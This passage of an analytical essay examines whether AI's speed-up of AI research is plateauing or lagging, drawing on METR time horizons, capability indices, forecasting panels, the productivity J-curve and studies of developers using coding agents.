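Google DeepMind's public models went from well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to competitive with them in the six months to November, which is another reason for doubt. If better internal AI had been the main driver of progress, the companies that had it should have increased their lead. DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, so its catching up is evidence against a runaway lead more than against a speed-up.

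Even if AI takes over AI research, other work may delay superintelligence. Tadepalli notes that METR's assessment doesn't cover how quickly an automated researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything, which may need data from outside AI research. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested how much this could matter with a variant of the AI Futures Project's model. The variant splits research judgement into two skills. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at scale, which a company can check by running them. The other is knowing whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to check.

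In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In ronbodkin's model, if research taste and a second skill both improve at that rate, AI beats top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second skill improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves back 20 months, to February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it.

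The forecasts of Ege Erdil, a co-author of the computer chess study that put *r* below 1, remained further from those of the AI Futures Project. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that either would justify preparing now.

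### A panel that expects 2050

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reported much later dates. The median expert expected the milestone in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century and would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't.

The milestone is AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI lags delays the date. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research, and could exist while AI was still worse than good lawyers or teachers at their jobs. The panel answered in April and May, before METR began its work at Anthropic.

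But the difference in milestones doesn't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project also forecast a similarly demanding milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Recent forecasting records support earlier dates than the panel's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect the panel to underestimate progress over the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves on tested tasks and still be right that the last occupations will take decades to automate.

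## How to tell a plateau from a lagged effect

People who accept the same measurements can still make very different forecasts for next year. If AI has made research 1.5 times as fast, that may be most of the speed-up it will ever produce, or the first visible part of a larger one. A plateau is a speed-up that has stopped growing because something limits it. A lagged effect is a speed-up whose cause is already present but which has not yet shown up in the measure people are watching.

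A plateau and a lagged effect can produce the same measurements at a given time, but they predict different later data. If an AI company stopped improving its models and its researchers kept using the existing ones, a lagged effect would keep raising their output for a while, as they learned to use the tools and as finished work reached the product. At a plateau, their output would stay the same, and giving them far more AI would do very little until somebody removed the limit.

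A company can see a plateau and a lagged effect at the same time. Its programmers may already get all the benefit they can from AI, while the code they wrote in spring has yet to affect a model that comes out in autumn. Anyone who claims that AI's effect has levelled off therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

### Why results arrive late

Adoption takes time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computation spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Those models probably did much less for OpenAI's research in 2025 than they do now.

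Fast growth from a small base is also hard to see in a total. Suppose AI produces 1% of a company's output and that part doubles every five months, while the rest stays constant. Total output is up 3% after 10 months, 15% after 20 and 63% after 30. AI-credited changes to public code show the same kind of growth. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits, or saved code changes, credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. It doesn't treat this as proof that programmers produced more usable software.

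Some gains come only after people reorganise their work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The bigger gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer to read proposed code changes, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But the reviewer saves people time only once they trust it enough to read less code themselves.

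Training and release add further delays, because a better method can help only models that have yet to be trained and released.

### Why a speed-up stops growing

A speed-up can stop growing because returns diminish, because chips or data run short, or because people still have to do a step they can't do much faster. Chips could run short for reasons outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also consider that the economy might grow too slowly to keep paying for ever larger research budgets.

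In computer security, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to fixing them. The size of the backlog can show whether the slower step is causing a lag or a plateau. Suppose a team used to write 100 code changes a week, each taking ten weeks to reach users, so that 1,000 were always in progress. AI then doubles the writing to 200 a week. If the only obstacle is the ten-week delay, work in progress rises to 2,000 and stays there, and deliveries double after ten weeks. If reviewers can handle no more than 130 changes a week, the backlog grows by 70 a week until people abandon some of the work.

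Anthropic considers the possibility that its exponential trends are really S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. It thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve without flattening. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an S-curve also looks exponential before it flattens.

A measure can also flatten because it is near its maximum, even if AI's effect is still growing. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, so that share can rise by less than 20 percentage points.

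### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Economists had the same problem with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a remark that *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applies to AI. American output per hour had been growing by roughly 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, despite heavy spending on computers. The effect only appeared in about 1995, when output per hour began to grow nearly twice as fast. Growth slowed again after a decade.

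The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described one mechanism for such delays, the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology also has to invest in training, new routines and new software. Statistics include the hours people spend on this but mostly leave out the value of what they build, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later.

Suppose a research team spends a fifth of its time rebuilding its routines around AI. If AI makes the remaining work 1.1 times as productive, measured output falls to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of its old level. Once AI makes that work 1.25 times as productive, output returns to its old level. When the rebuilding ends, output rises to 1.25 times its old level without any further improvement in AI.

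This precedent is an unreliable guide for two reasons. Millions of firms had to learn to use computers, while a handful of AI companies both make the coding agents and use them first. OpenAI's median researcher went from modest to heavy use in under eight months, so a lag of decades inside these companies is implausible. The tools also change much faster than computers did, so a company may still be reorganising around one model when the next arrives. That could prolong the disruption or make the eventual gain larger.

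People also remember the computer paradox because the gains eventually came. Technologies that never raised productivity much are less famous, so the precedent shows that a flat measure can precede a rise, but not how often it does. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down. That slowdown could have been the bottom of a J-curve, but the developers did not clearly get faster as they gained experience with the tool.

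### Two curves that look alike

An invented example shows how long it can take to distinguish growth from a plateau. Let uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, start at 0.125. On one curve, this part doubles every 5 months indefinitely. On the other, it starts out growing almost as fast but levels off at 2, so uplift never passes 3x. After *t* months:

growing: uplift = 1 + 0.125 × 2^(t/5)

levelling off: uplift = 1 + 2 / (1 + 15 × 2^(−t/5))

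| Month | Growing | Levelling off | Gain over the last 5 months, levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13x | 1.13x | |
| 5 | 1.25x | 1.24x | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.50x | 1.42x | 0.19 |
| 15 | 2.0x | 1.7x | 0.27 |
| 20 | 3.0x | 2.0x | 0.34 |
| 25 | 5.0x | 2.4x | 0.33 |
| 30 | 9.0x | 2.6x | 0.26 |

At month 10 the curves differ by only 0.08. The confidence interval for the ten returning developers in METR's second trial ran from about 0.92x to 1.61x, which would include both values. By month 20 the curves differ by almost 1, and even a rough survey should detect that, as long as respondents don't exaggerate more than they used to.

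Forecasters also don't know the doubling time in advance. Someone who saw only the first ten months of the levelling curve could fit a steady exponential with a doubling time of 5.7 months. The fit would be off by less than 0.01 at month 5, but it would predict an uplift of 2.4x at month 20 and 5.8x at month 30, when the true values are 2.0x and 2.6x.

People whose progress follows the levelling curve would notice the largest improvements around month 20, long after its growth rate had started to fall. A better warning sign is the factor by which uplift minus 1 grows every five months. This factor stays at 2 on the growing curve, but on the levelling curve it falls from 1.9 to 1.8, 1.7, 1.5 and then 1.3. Detecting the fall requires precise measurements, especially at the start, when uplift minus 1 is small.

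If uplift is measured late, it takes even longer to tell the two curves apart. With a five-month delay, the available measure at month 20 shows 2.0x on one curve and 1.7x on the other.

### Why capability indices react late

Research speed determines how fast an index such as the ECI rises, so a sudden doubling of research speed leaves today's score unchanged. If the score goes from gaining 15 points a year to gaining 30, it is only about 4 points above its old trend after three months. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7, so a 4-point difference would fall within the uncertainty of a single model's score.

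A gradual acceleration is even harder to see. If the pace rises steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over twelve months, the score is half a point above the old trend after three months, 2 points after six and 7.5 after twelve. A three-month delay between a discovery and the model that uses it would make each of these gains appear three months later.

A plateau in uplift also takes a while to show in an index. Cotra notes that AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at a faster pace. But if that help stops growing, the pace falls only gradually. Jones's equation gives a rough timing. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, with staff and chips growing just fast enough to maintain that pace. AI then doubles the pace, but its contribution to research effort never grows again. If β, the exponent for rising difficulty, is 1, the pace falls to 1.4 times the original after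 six months and 1.2 times after a year. If β is 0.25, the pace is still 1.6 times the original after a year.

An index in this position would rise steeply and then slowly return to its old slope, without losing the points it had gained. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast for a year. If AI was responsible, this is some evidence that AI's contribution was still growing. But METR's range includes 1.6, so it doesn't rule out a plateau with a low β.

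Epoch AI tested for acceleration by comparing a straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and four smooth curves. The smooth curves could bend only upwards, so they are suitable for finding acceleration but not a gradual levelling off.

### The time-horizon slowdown that has not come

METR's time horizons can be checked against a prediction with specific dates. *METR Time Horizons*, posted early in 2026, estimated that the horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months before. It predicted that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return fully to the old pace in 2027. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Companies had started by using very little computation on it and could multiply that amount cheaply, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing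 budget.

Even if the acceleration was temporary, the later slowdown would not undo its effect. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons would be about ten times as long as if they had doubled every 7 months.

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 with a new set of tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. So the slowdown predicted for 2026 had not appeared by late November, and the prediction for 2027 can't be tested yet.

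In August 2025, a reader could easily have mistaken a delay for a limit and concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning was running out of gains. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for the time horizon at about 135 days, compared with 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might already have produced an 8-hour horizon, but there had been no very large jumps. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours.

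The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, its 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. Reaching a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings from 12 hours and 2.9 from 5.3 hours, while going from 66 hours to 40 would be a decline. We therefore can't tell from two models whether the trend has slowed.

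The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are too long by the same factor, they still double at the same rate. The doubling time could be wrong if METR used faster people to time the longer tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

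Progress also seems to depend on how much reliability is required. In comments on *METR Time Horizons*, readers noted that horizons at 80% reliability seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, while those at 50% kept rising quickly. The difference may come from noise in the 50% estimates. Or AI may have been learning to complete longer tasks some of the time but not dependably, which would limit how much work people could hand over.

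The November update also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap, but METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to find out whether it is closing.

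### The jump at Mythos Preview

Two months after Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's internal index. The old trend would have added 2.6 points in that time. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists four possible explanations for the jump, which imply different results for later models.

If the score was a fluke, later models should return to the old trend. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of training computation, scores should stay higher but rise at their old pace, because the company can't keep increasing computation by that much. If AI was acquiring general skills for long tasks, progress on those tasks should keep accelerating. If AI was making researchers much faster, scores should keep rising faster than before. Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible.

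Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was roughly five times as large. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that an outside guess at its training compute was close to the industry's long-run trend, so the increase in size may have been unusual for Anthropic but not for the industry.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who had made the advances without much help from the AI models available at the time. By the company's account, then, the feedback loop did not cause the jump. Any help that Mythos Preview gave researchers would show up only in its successors.

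Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 scored in line with the old trend. This is weak evidence against an acceleration, because Mythos Preview had little time to contribute to Opus 4.7's development. Opus 4.7 was also probably in a smaller size class.

One month is too short to tell whether scores jumped once or also began rising faster. Mythos Preview was about 5 points above the old trend line. If that was a single jump, a model six months later should still be about 5 points above the line. If the pace also doubled, the later model should be about 13 points above it. After one month, the two predictions differ by just over a point, which is too small to detect. METR found a steeper line in the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which is evidence against a fluke or a single jump being the whole explanation.

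Todd also suggested watching the price of computing power, which had fallen by about 30% a year, then risen 30% in four months. Rising prices would fit an acceleration, since better AI makes each chip more valuable. They would also fit a plateau caused by a chip shortage, so prices alone can't distinguish between the two.

### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of how much of the gain from faster coding reaches finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's data on AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then followed both for 30 weeks. The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as people type), agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

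| Output per developer | Autocomplete alone | All tools together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.5x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 1.4x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 1.1x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.3x |

Commits rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for people's work on reviewing and releasing it.

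The fitted model implies a severe limit on how much tools that only help write code can increase releases. Multiplying lines of code by 3.3, as autocomplete did, should raise releases by 9.1%, while unlimited code would raise them by only 9.5%. By this estimate, autocomplete had already reached its plateau, and a better version would have made almost no difference to releases.

The later agents got past this limit because they help with more than writing code. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by about 20%, roughly double what the model predicts from their effect on lines of code alone. The bottleneck moved to a later stage, so the gains from AI may keep growing after one kind of tool plateaus.

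Part of the gap could still be due to a lag. Releases rose gradually after adoption, as one would expect if software takes months to finish. Thirty weeks may be too short to see the whole effect.

To test whether developers simply needed time to learn, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its launch. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete in 2022, who had the same AI model throughout, saw their gain level off after an initial burst and not grow again. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain leveled off during the Opus 4 and 4.1 period, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. This comparison is close to an experiment that holds the model fixed. It suggests that individual developers get most of the benefit of a given model within weeks, and that further gains depend mainly on better models.

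*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that activity in open-source projects rose briefly after they adopted coding agents and then declined, though in its main group the decline was not statistically significant. Such a decline is weak evidence that AI's own effect has reached a limit, because a short burst of activity is common after people adopt any tool. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, which had no AI features, made 137% more commits in the first week but no more than usual in the long run.

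The effect on what people use is even weaker in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or users need longer to find the good ones.

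An AI company's equivalent of a release is a new model, and its researchers can use each other's unfinished tools without waiting for customers. The gap could therefore be smaller at AI companies.

### Observations that would separate the two

| Observation | Expected with a lag | Expected at a plateau | What is available in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output while the AI model stays the same | Keeps rising | Stays level | Public developers' gains settled within weeks; AI companies have published nothing comparable |
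| Unfinished work | Rises, then holds steady | Keeps growing | Reports of backlogs at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no regular counts |
| Releases compared with code | The gap narrows after some months | The gap remains | Still wide in data up to March 2026 |
| Slope of a capability index a year after a speed-up | Steeper than before | Drifting back towards the old slope | Steeper at Anthropic; too early to tell on the public index |
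| Adding chips without adding AI workers | Little immediate change in output | A large gain, if chips are the limit | No public experiment |
| Tests of research judgement | Scores improve as new models and methods come into use | Scores stay low while coding improves | Too few rounds to show a trend |

The missing evidence on chips may be the easiest to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computation, or both. If a manager answered 5%, 40% and 60%, more researchers would barely help without more computation, so AI that only adds labour would be close to its limit. Answers of 40%, 5% and 60% would suggest the company could still gain a lot from more AI labour.

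These answers would be opinions, with the same weaknesses as answers to other staff surveys. A company could check them by randomly giving some teams extra computation and others extra AI labour, then comparing their results. That would cost more than a survey, but less than the same experiment with human researchers.
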